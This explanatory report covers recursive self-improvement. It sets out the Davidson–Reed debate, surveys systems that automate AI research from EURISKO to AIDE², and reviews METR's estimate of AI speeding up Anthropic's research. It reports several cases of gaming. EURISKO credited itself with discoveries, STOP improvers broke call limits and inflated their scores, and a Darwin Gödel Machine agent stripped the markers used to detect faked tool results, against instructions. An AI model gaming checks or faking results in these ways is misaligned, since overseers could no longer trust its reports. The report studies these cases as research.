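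Davidson's account leaves out the last column. If every step has to wait three months for results from outside, the wait adds 25% to the length of the first step and 84% to the fourth. Steps keep getting shorter but never fall below three months. The wait takes up a growing share of each step because intelligence can't shorten it, while the rest of the loop speeds up. AI research has few such waits apart from long training runs, but medicine has many.

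The paradigm tax would probably grow for a while and then level off. The first machine-made technique would be used alongside familiar tools that people have written about at length. By the tenth, most of the tools might be machine-made, and the system would have to teach its successors nearly all of them. The tax would then stop growing because there would be no more human documentation to lose. A tax that levels off fits Davidson's picture better than one that grows forever, though the early steps could still be disappointing.

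A learning method invented in a data centre seems to be at a greater disadvantage where a system has to rely on its own judgement of quality. The answers R-Zero chose by majority vote became less accurate as its problems got harder, and Song and colleagues' models soon stopped making useful judgements of their own work. DeepSeek kept its proof checker ahead of its proof writer by giving the checker more computation, but computation is scarce if the stock of chips is fixed.

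The most striking recent evidence points the other way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published for 13 models, which measure how well each predicts a fixed set of code it hadn't trained on. Their error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A steadily worsening shortage of human data ought to have slowed this improvement.

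However, a backlog of human work could explain much of the jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around the time of the jump as two years of research arriving at once. The test set also came from OpenAI's own codebase, and a company has plenty of data on its own code.

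The evidence suggests that the handicap is small and roughly constant for AI research and mathematics, but that it grows for work without a checker, at least over the few rounds anyone has tried. Both conclusions come from systems that still had plenty of human data, and no loop has yet run far enough without it to show how the steps change.

### When organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations change more slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. For instance, even if AI finds promising drugs faster, clinical trials still take years. The three don't treat that delay as fixed,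 and want to know which parts of testing could safely go faster.

They also tested leading AI agents on open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They think the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

Patel argued in December that slow adoption of AI is mostly an excuse for its missing skills. He quoted Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately and expects human-level AI to do the same. The argument works well for hiring, since firms regularly take on strangers, but less well for drug trials and professional licences, which delay excellent workers as well as mediocre ones.

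How slow organisations affect RSI depends on whether Davidson or Reed is right about learning. If Davidson is right, a hospital that waits five years to adopt AI delays the benefits to its patients but doesn't make the AI less capable. If Reed is right, the wait also delays the AI in learning medicine, so the pace at which organisations change limits capability too.

### What would settle it

Reed and Davidson agree on more than their titles suggest. Both accept that trained networks transfer badly, that today's methods need too much data, and that no system will master most jobs without some contact with them. Davidson grants that data could significantly delay the initial automation of AI research. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible and doubts that the world will look remotely normal in 50 years. Both thank Herbie Bradley, whose view that AI labs aren't cut off from the world shaped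 Reed's essay, and whose division of data problems into quantity, quality and coverage organises Davidson's paper. Their remaining disagreement is about how much real experience a good learning algorithm needs. Transformer puts the difference in timing at months on one side and perhaps five or 20 years on the other.

A lab could test this by taking a learning method developed only on digital tasks and measuring how much it reduces the data needed to learn unfamiliar software and unfamiliar jobs such as running a warehouse shift. A tenfold reduction on both would support Davidson. If the reduction was tenfold on software but almost nothing in the warehouse, Reed would be right that the method was fitted to the data centre.

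*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Ege Erdil, who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts it above 50%. Even Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Neither success alone would show that a learning method works outside the data centre, because a company could get there by having its AI practise on thousands of games and millions of shirts. A better test would compare how many hours the system and a person new to the game each need to learn a game released after the system's training ended.

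Another sign to watch is the number of human experts needed to teach a model each new skill. In June, Patel estimated that it was at least hundreds. If that number falls sharply as models improve, they are becoming better learners. If it stays the same while the list of skills grows, that would support Reed's piecemeal account. Total spending on expertise would be a less useful measure, since companies might keep buying expert data simply because it is cheap next to what it earns them.

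Outsiders can see very little of this. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring how much of the gain from better software really comes from data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks AI companies to publish the measurements of algorithmic progress that they probably already make every few months.

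## What have attempts to automate AI research shown?

Davidson's plan needs a machine that invents better ways of learning. Researchers have been trying to build one since the 1970s, and their programs have repeatedly found improvements that also worked on new problems. There is much less evidence that an improved program was better at finding the next improvement.

### AM and EURISKO

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, completed AM, a program that searched for interesting mathematics. He gave it about 115 basic concepts, such as sets, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for creating new concepts and scoring how interesting they were. One heuristic was to look at the extreme cases of any interesting function. AM applied this to a function that finds a number's divisors, which led it to numbers with very few divisors, and so to the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's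 conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It couldn't prove anything, so its own scores and Lenat's opinion determined what counted as a discovery.

After a while AM produced mostly dull concepts. Lenat thought heuristics written for sets worked less well on numbers, and AM had no way to write new ones. His next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could rewrite another. This let the program revise part of its improver, which is *I* in Liu and colleagues' formula.

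EURISKO's best-known success came in a naval wargame set in space, in which players design a fleet within a fixed budget. The program fought simulated battles overnight, and each morning Lenat reviewed the results and threw out the bad ideas. Its fleet, mostly slow, heavily armoured ships, won the American championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules the next year, and EURISKO won again with a new design. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and the program about 40%.

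The rewriting of heuristics also went wrong. EURISKO scored each heuristic by the value of the discoveries it had contributed to. One new heuristic quickly rose to nearly the highest possible score. Lenat eventually found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable discovery appeared. This reward hacking was possible because heuristics could edit the records that determined their scores.

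In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown tried to explain why progress had stalled. AM represented mathematical functions as short programs in the language Lisp, whose basic operations resemble those of set theory, so a small random change to a meaningful function often produced another meaningful one. Heuristics were longer, and a small change usually turned them into nonsense. EURISKO did better once people had worked out a format that split each heuristic into many small parts, but the program couldn't invent such formats. Lenat concluded that EURISKO lacked everyday knowledge, and spent most of his later career on Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

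The evidence from AM and EURISKO is weak. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's description of AM didn't match what the code did. Lenat never measured whether the heuristics that EURISKO wrote helped it find further heuristics faster.

### Searching for network designs and learning rules

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google automated the design of neural networks for recognising images, a job that had taken human researchers years. A controller network wrote descriptions of other networks, a program trained each of them, and reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to write descriptions like those of the accurate ones. The search used 800 graphics chips and tried 12,800 designs. The researchers measured accuracy on images that the networks hadn't trained on. Google researchers then used tiny images to search for a small building block, and the gain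 carried over to the harder problem of full-sized photographs, where a network made of stacked copies of the block beat the best human design by about 1.2 percentage points.

It was less clear how much the search itself had contributed. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random from the set that DARTS, a leading search method, had searched. Their best random design made errors on 2.85% of test images, against 2.76% for DARTS, and random search did slightly better than DARTS on a language task. The people who defined the set had put so much knowledge into it that even random choices were good.

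AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google presented in 2020, removed most of that knowledge. It built whole learning algorithms from about 65 basic mathematical operations, starting with empty programs. The search repeatedly copied a good program, changed the copy at random, and discarded the oldest program. Good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion, so random search had little chance of finding one. The evolutionary search rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, along with several refinements. Its best program scored about 84% at telling two kinds of image apart, compared with 82% for a simple human-designed network, and it also did better than that network on other image collections.

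AutoML-Zero shows that a search can find a learning algorithm with hardly any human examples. But it used a great deal of computation to reach ideas that people had found decades earlier. In 2023, another Google team started a similar search from a good human algorithm instead of an empty program. That search found Lion, a rule for updating a network's weights, which Google later used in its advertising models.

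The strongest result of this kind appeared in *Nature* in October 2025. Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind had a computer discover a reinforcement learning rule:

1. Many agents play different games. Each one learns by moving its outputs towards targets that a second network, the meta-network, supplies.
2. The meta-network computes these targets from the agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the meta-network can find its own uses for them.
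3. After several updates, training adjusts the meta-network so that its targets would have led the agents to higher rewards.

A learning rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat the human-designed rules on those games, including MuZero's. It also beat them on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that were not used to discover it, and would have come third in a 2021 competition at the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, discovered on 103 environments, did better than the first on several unfamiliar tests.

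These results give some support to both sides of the argument about learning methods invented in a data centre. Davidson expects such methods to transfer, and this rule did. Reed says that researchers need varied problems to find them, and more varied games did produce a better rule. But the discovery process didn't improve. People designed the procedure that trained the meta-network, and the new rule wasn't used to find its successor.

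### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models made it practical to search over ordinary programs, because a model can propose sensible changes where EURISKO mostly produced nonsense. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied this to the improver itself. Their first improver was a short program that asked GPT-4 for better versions of some code, scored the replies and returned the best one. They then ran the improver on its own code:

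*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

Here *L* is the language model, which never changes, and *û* measures an improver by the average score of its solutions on a set of tasks. Some of GPT-4's rewrites made the improver keep several promising solutions at once or take more risks early in a search than late.

Zelikman and colleagues developed the improvers on one puzzle, working out a hidden rule from examples with some wrong labels. They then gave the original improver and an improved one the same starting solutions to five new tasks:

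| New task | Starting solution | After the original improver | After the improved one |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to sites | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maximum cut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Hidden rule, no wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is better evidence of a recursive gain than anything from EURISKO or the architecture searches, because a system that makes improvements was itself improved, and its advantage carried over to new tasks.

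But the loop worked only with a capable model. With GPT-3.5, the improver started at 65%, slightly above the 61% with GPT-4, but its average score then fell from round to round. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. With the open model Mixtral, the score also fell, but more gradually. Rewriting the improver can multiply the skill a model has, but a model that makes more bad changes than good ones will make the improver worse.

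Some gains weren't real. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce limits on the number of calls to the model, improvers that exceeded the limits scored higher, so the loop selected them. On the hidden-rule puzzle, one improver returned its answers in an unexpected format and received an accuracy score of over 1,000%.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, applied this kind of search to the company's own computing. An engineer supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Gemini models propose edits, and the system runs and scores the results. It keeps good programs in a database, which the models draw on for their next proposals. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method required.

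One of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, according to DeepMind's paper on the system. AlphaEvolve also sped up a central operation in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it helped to build its own successor, which was a commercial product rather than an experiment.

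The loop's gain was small, however. If each generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take about 69 generations, and DeepMind says each cycle takes months. Faster training also doesn't make Gemini better at proposing edits, unless DeepMind uses the saved computation to train a stronger model. The paper reports no test of whether AlphaEvolve works better with a Gemini model it helped train.

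### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody can prove such things about a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The model stays fixed and the agent edits the code:

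1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have it examine records of its own attempts at coding problems, propose a new feature, and build that feature into its own code.
3. Test the new agent on coding problems.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of problems on a subset of SWE-bench, up from 20% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. For instance, the agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to try a problem several times and pick the best solution.

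The archive mattered a good deal. When the system always chose the highest-scoring agent in step 1, it reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench, and when it kept only the latest agent, it made very little progress. The best agent's lineage included two versions that scored lower than their parents, which a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing. The agents it edited improved at first, then levelled off well below the full system. This suggests that the improved agents were better editors as well as better programmers. But the agents being edited soon differed between the two runs, and those in the full system may have been easier to improve.

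The gains carried over much better from SWE-bench than from Polyglot. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the first agent's score and nearly matching the agent developed on Polyglot. It also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising that model's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. The agent developed on Polyglot had used OpenAI's o3-mini, and its gain was little more than one percentage point when the researchers switched to either of two Claude models. Much of what that run found probably compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

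In a further experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its model from pretending to use tools. The model sometimes wrote out a test command and a made-up result without running anything. To detect this, the researchers inserted special markers into the record whenever the agent really used a tool, then looked for text in which the model had copied them. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the markers, against instructions. The check then had nothing to find, and the model could go on inventing results. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, but not the markers.

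### Eight days of AIDE²

The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) relayed the company Weco AI's announcement of the "first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement". An AI research agent had rewritten another agent for eight days without supervision, and the result beat an agent that Weco's staff had spent two years developing. Weco published the details in September in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The system, called AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve the code for a set of AI research tasks on a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data that the inner agent never sees.

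The system accepted seven of the outer agent's 99 proposed rewrites. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's human-built agent. The accepted versions divided their effort among several approaches instead of always refining the current best, and they stopped copying the full history of the task into every request to the model. On two of the tests, the second change made a typical request about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for experiments.

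Seven accepted rewrites may sound like steady progress, but a loop that never found a real improvement would accept some as well. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out how many. If all the differences between scores are random noise, the second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. With a starting agent and 99 equally good rewrites, the expected number accepted is

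1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Weco ran the whole procedure two more times, which produced two and four accepted rewrites. The three runs averaged 4.3 accepted rewrites, so the number accepted is no evidence of improvement.

The tests on new problems are much better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tried the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the run. It did better than the starting agent on all four and at least matched the human-built one. One benchmark involved the core of a physics-based weather model, unlike anything in the run, and its gains were among the largest. An agent from halfway through the run did better than the final one on two of the four, so the evidence that the last few rewrites improved the agent is weaker than the evidence that the run as a whole did.

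The agents also cheated less. When writing code for graphics chips, the starting agent produced speedups that appeared in an isolated test but did not carry over to real training runs in 55% of cases, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-built one. Nothing in the run directly rewarded cheating less, but the outer loop scored agents on hidden data, which penalises tricks that improve only the visible score. That may be why AIDE² avoided the problems of EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine here.

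Comparing eight days with two years is misleading, because humans spent those two years building the agent that did the rewriting. AIDE² was a very good demonstration of automated AI research, but that agent stayed fixed for the entire run, so no agent improved its own improver.

Srikanth and colleagues tested that separately, in what they call an ignition test. The human-built agent and the step-47 agent each tried to improve the step-47 agent, in three runs of 50 steps. Final scores averaged 0.782 with the human-built agent as the improver and 0.780 with the step-47 agent. The runs with the step-47 agent got close to their final score in about half as many steps, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because three runs are too few to separate a small difference from luck. They didn't try the starting agent as an improver, so it's also unclear whether the rewrites had made the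 agent any better at this job.

### Do agents change how models learn?

The self-rewriting systems changed the code around a model but not the model itself. A better training algorithm would bring a larger recursive gain, because every later model would inherit it. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current agents can produce one. The researchers gave each agent ten research projects, each with a different type of training algorithm, and four hours on one chip to improve each algorithm. They then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with a test the agent couldn't use.

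A score of 0.1 represents the project's original algorithm, and 1.0 is a perfect result. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than two-fifths of the attempts made the project worse.

Most of the agents didn't change the learning method. Of the 263 submissions that changed something, 141 only adjusted how the training ran, such as its length or step size. The remaining 122 changed what the model learned from or how it learned. They scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the other 141, partly because stronger systems made such changes more often. Letting agents reason for longer raised the share of such changes from 8% at the lowest setting to about 64% at the highest.

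The perfect scores came from a project that used RL to train a model to solve puzzles. Agents replaced the RL with imitation. They generated many puzzles, computed the best move at every step and trained the model to copy it. One agent used the imitation learning method DAgger, with a program instead of a human expert supplying the right answers. This is a practical way around the shortage of demonstrations, but it only works on problems that software can already solve.

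The low scores look worse than they are, because a perfect result on some of these tasks would require predicting text or molecules with no uncertainty, which no algorithm could do. Chi and colleagues also didn't measure how human researchers would do in four hours, and labs have released stronger models since August. The benchmark is better evidence of what agents choose to change than of how far they are from a human expert.

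### Testing the improver

Chen and colleagues found in their audit that the gap in Weco's evidence is typical of the field. They examined every study on the preprint server arXiv up to mid-October 2026 that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and found 90 that applied the term to a working system of their own. Of these, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing it, and only 22% ran the whole loop more than once and tested the results properly.

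The true figures may be lower. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and in a random sample that people checked, only 45% of the studies used separate tasks. The audit also can't cover unpublished work inside the big labs.

Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver. Nearly all offered some comparison as evidence, but only four gave the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget. Several others compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it couldn't, as Zhang and colleagues did with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

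Chen and colleagues show why that isn't enough. Suppose any improver would add 0.1 to system A and 0.8 to system B, because B has an easily fixed flaw. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one appears eight times as good, although the two are identical. A better improver can also look worse if it works on a system close to the maximum score, where there is little left to gain. Recording more rounds of the same run doesn't help, because the improver and the system it works on keep changing together.

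The experiment that would show a recursive gain is simple to describe:

1. Make two copies of one starting system.
2. Give one to the old improver and one to the new, with the same tasks and the same budget.
3. Test what each produces on problems that neither improver has used.
4. Repeat this several times, preferably from several starting systems.

If *g*(*s*, *I*) is the average gain when improver *I* works on system *s*, the new improver is better at that starting point when

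*g*(*s*, *I*_new) > *g*(*s*, *I*_old)

Few studies have compared a revised improver with the original, and most found that the revised one did better. In MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a released system, and a version revised once added 7.2 points to an identical copy. The revised improver also did better in two other studies, though one of them used a single model as agent, judge and improver, and its gains didn't appear on two benchmarks that used executable tests. In the fourth study, the Self-Taught Optimizer, the improvers got better with GPT-4 and worse with the weaker models.

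So recursive gains happen, at least for a step or two in work that a computer can score. Showing that they compound would take a series of these comparisons in which each new improver beats the last by a growing margin. That would be expensive, because each comparison would need more than Weco's six runs of 50 steps, which weren't enough to tell two improvers apart.

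## How much does AI speed up AI research today?

Weco's agents and the other self-improving programs are small enough for outsiders to test. The big AI companies use their models for their own research on a far larger scale and have commercial reasons to keep the results private. The best outside estimate of the effect comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mainly because of AI. The estimate applies only to tasks with clear answers, and most of the best evidence behind it is secret.

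### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to its study of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data also covered unreleased models, but Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

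In findings published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the judgement to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose when it did so. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further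 over the next year.

METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It disclosed that Anthropic had offered one team member a job, which the person declined, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. None of this suggests that METR distorted its findings, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill is a weaker check than one with a legal right of access.

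Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In its public August report, the company described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two estimates rest on much of the same internal data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

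### What the index measures

The public part of METR's case relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that together they predict the model's score:

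*s* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *s* is the share of the benchmark that the model gets right, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting these values to all the known scores lets the index compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark.

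Analysts look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. For Anthropic's models, METR got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the past year brought about as much progress as two years did before.

The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one version of the analysis. METR's other versions gave estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. The version that included models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. The data may understate how fast Anthropic was progressing before October 2025, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 could be too low.

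Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, someone could still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

All these figures describe how fast scores rise on an artificial scale, so a slope twice as steep doesn't mean that models gain twice as much useful ability each year, or that researchers get twice as much done. The scale also becomes less reliable as models approach full marks. Under the formula, a rise from 97% to 99% on a benchmark counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 75%, so a few wrongly marked questions can shift a model's position a lot. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

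A benchmark also needs answers that somebody can score, so the index doesn't cover whether a model can choose a promising line of research or recognise that an experiment isn't worth running. METR considers the link between its estimate and broader ability uncertain, and in capability tests from the same month it found models much weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

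METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain and that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

After Anthropic's Mythos Preview model scored far above the earlier trend, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised two rival explanations. Anthropic may have trained bigger models, and it may also tune its models to its internal benchmarks. METR, which saw the compute figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

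New training methods may also explain some of the acceleration. In April, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models. People developed the method for training these models, which uses RL to teach them to work through a problem in writing before answering. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but thinks AI is responsible for most of the speed-up now.

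A harder objection to answer concerns a different use of chips. Besides training finished models, a company uses computing power to test its researchers' ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI helps researchers produce more ideas, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test those ideas. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

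progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is the computing power for experiments. If *K* stays on its old trend, labour has to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the rate of progress. If the company also doubles *K*, doubling labour is enough, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and computing power a factor of 1.37. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

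The extra experiments are partly an effect of AI if Anthropic ran them only because AI had given it more to test. But a loop limited to a fixed stock of chips would not get those extra experiments, so Tadepalli's lower share is the better guide to how such a loop would do. Even so, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought.

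### Counting code

Companies more often cite how much of their code AI writes. Early in 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quoted a figure of 70% to 90% for AI's share of the code used to develop Anthropic's future models. By May, according to Tom's Hardware, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its own software. In August the company would say only that the share was a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

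A share like this shows who writes the code, but little about how much research gets done. Compilers, which translate programs into instructions a chip can run, have written nearly all machine code for decades, but nobody would say they do nearly all the programming.

The amount of code is somewhat more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025. It calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

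In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research. Researchers also read, plan and interpret results, so their output depends on code and on everything else they do. A simple economic model of this is

output ∝ (code)^*a* × (other work)^(1−*a*)

where *a* is the share of their time that researchers spend coding. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^*a*. That is 1.5 if coding takes a fifth of their time, 2 if it takes a third and 2.8 if it takes half. Kwa compared several models and found that, under his assumptions, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output in all of them.

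One of those assumptions is that a line of code does as much as it used to. If agents need twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold rise in code is only a fourfold rise in coding work done. With coding at a third of the work, the gain then falls from 2 to about 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion.

Anthropic has also published test results, which are better evidence of what the models can do. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. On another internal test, in which new models try to make training code run faster, the best speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

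A lab would gain less than the second result suggests, because specialists have usually optimised its real training code already. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's total training time by 1% when it worked on Google's code. The first result is harder to discount, since vague tasks are closer to ordinary work than most benchmarks. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and nobody outside the company has audited the figures.

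### Asking the researchers

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can be very wrong, as a 2025 trial by METR showed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

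The trial is weak evidence about today's tools because it used models from early 2025. In newer data that METR (2026) published in February, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back tasks that METR might have required them to do unaided. Those were likely the tasks where AI helped most.

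When METR (2026) later surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The gap makes sense because people use AI for low-value jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and doing those jobs quickly doesn't add much. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to think these answers are too high.

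Staff at Anthropic have reported much larger gains, of around fourfold with Mythos Preview and later, informally, twelvefold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and while thinking. Greenblatt considered a gain that large very unlikely.

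METR's assessment makes the staff's reports more believable but doesn't confirm them. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate. Cotra calculates that doubling the overall rate of progress might require researchers to work about ten times as fast, which is close to what the staff report.

A badly designed survey can mislead even if everyone answers accurately. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied on a survey of its staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

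METR's other criticism was that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could fully automate research. By October, METR judged that such a speed-up was probably under way at Anthropic.

### Counting discoveries

Discoveries are harder to misjudge than one's own productivity, because other people can check them. METR's *Notes* describe an August 2026 study in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to examine whether language models had made discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms more frequent. An earlier METR project separated human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

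But a rising count can have several causes. If cheap AI tools bring thousands of new people into the search for security flaws, the number of discoveries will rise even if each takes as much work as before. Public records also leave out what companies keep private, including many advances in training, so a lab could double its rate of progress without any change in the published record.

AI systems have settled many well-known open problems in mathematics within a few months, which leaves little doubt that AI can greatly speed up research when proof checkers are available. These results are weaker evidence about AI research, where a promising idea can work in a small model and fail in a large one.

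### What people still decide

In its November primer, the AI Security Institute describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test ideas, though people still decide what to pursue. METR similarly found that AI at Anthropic can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

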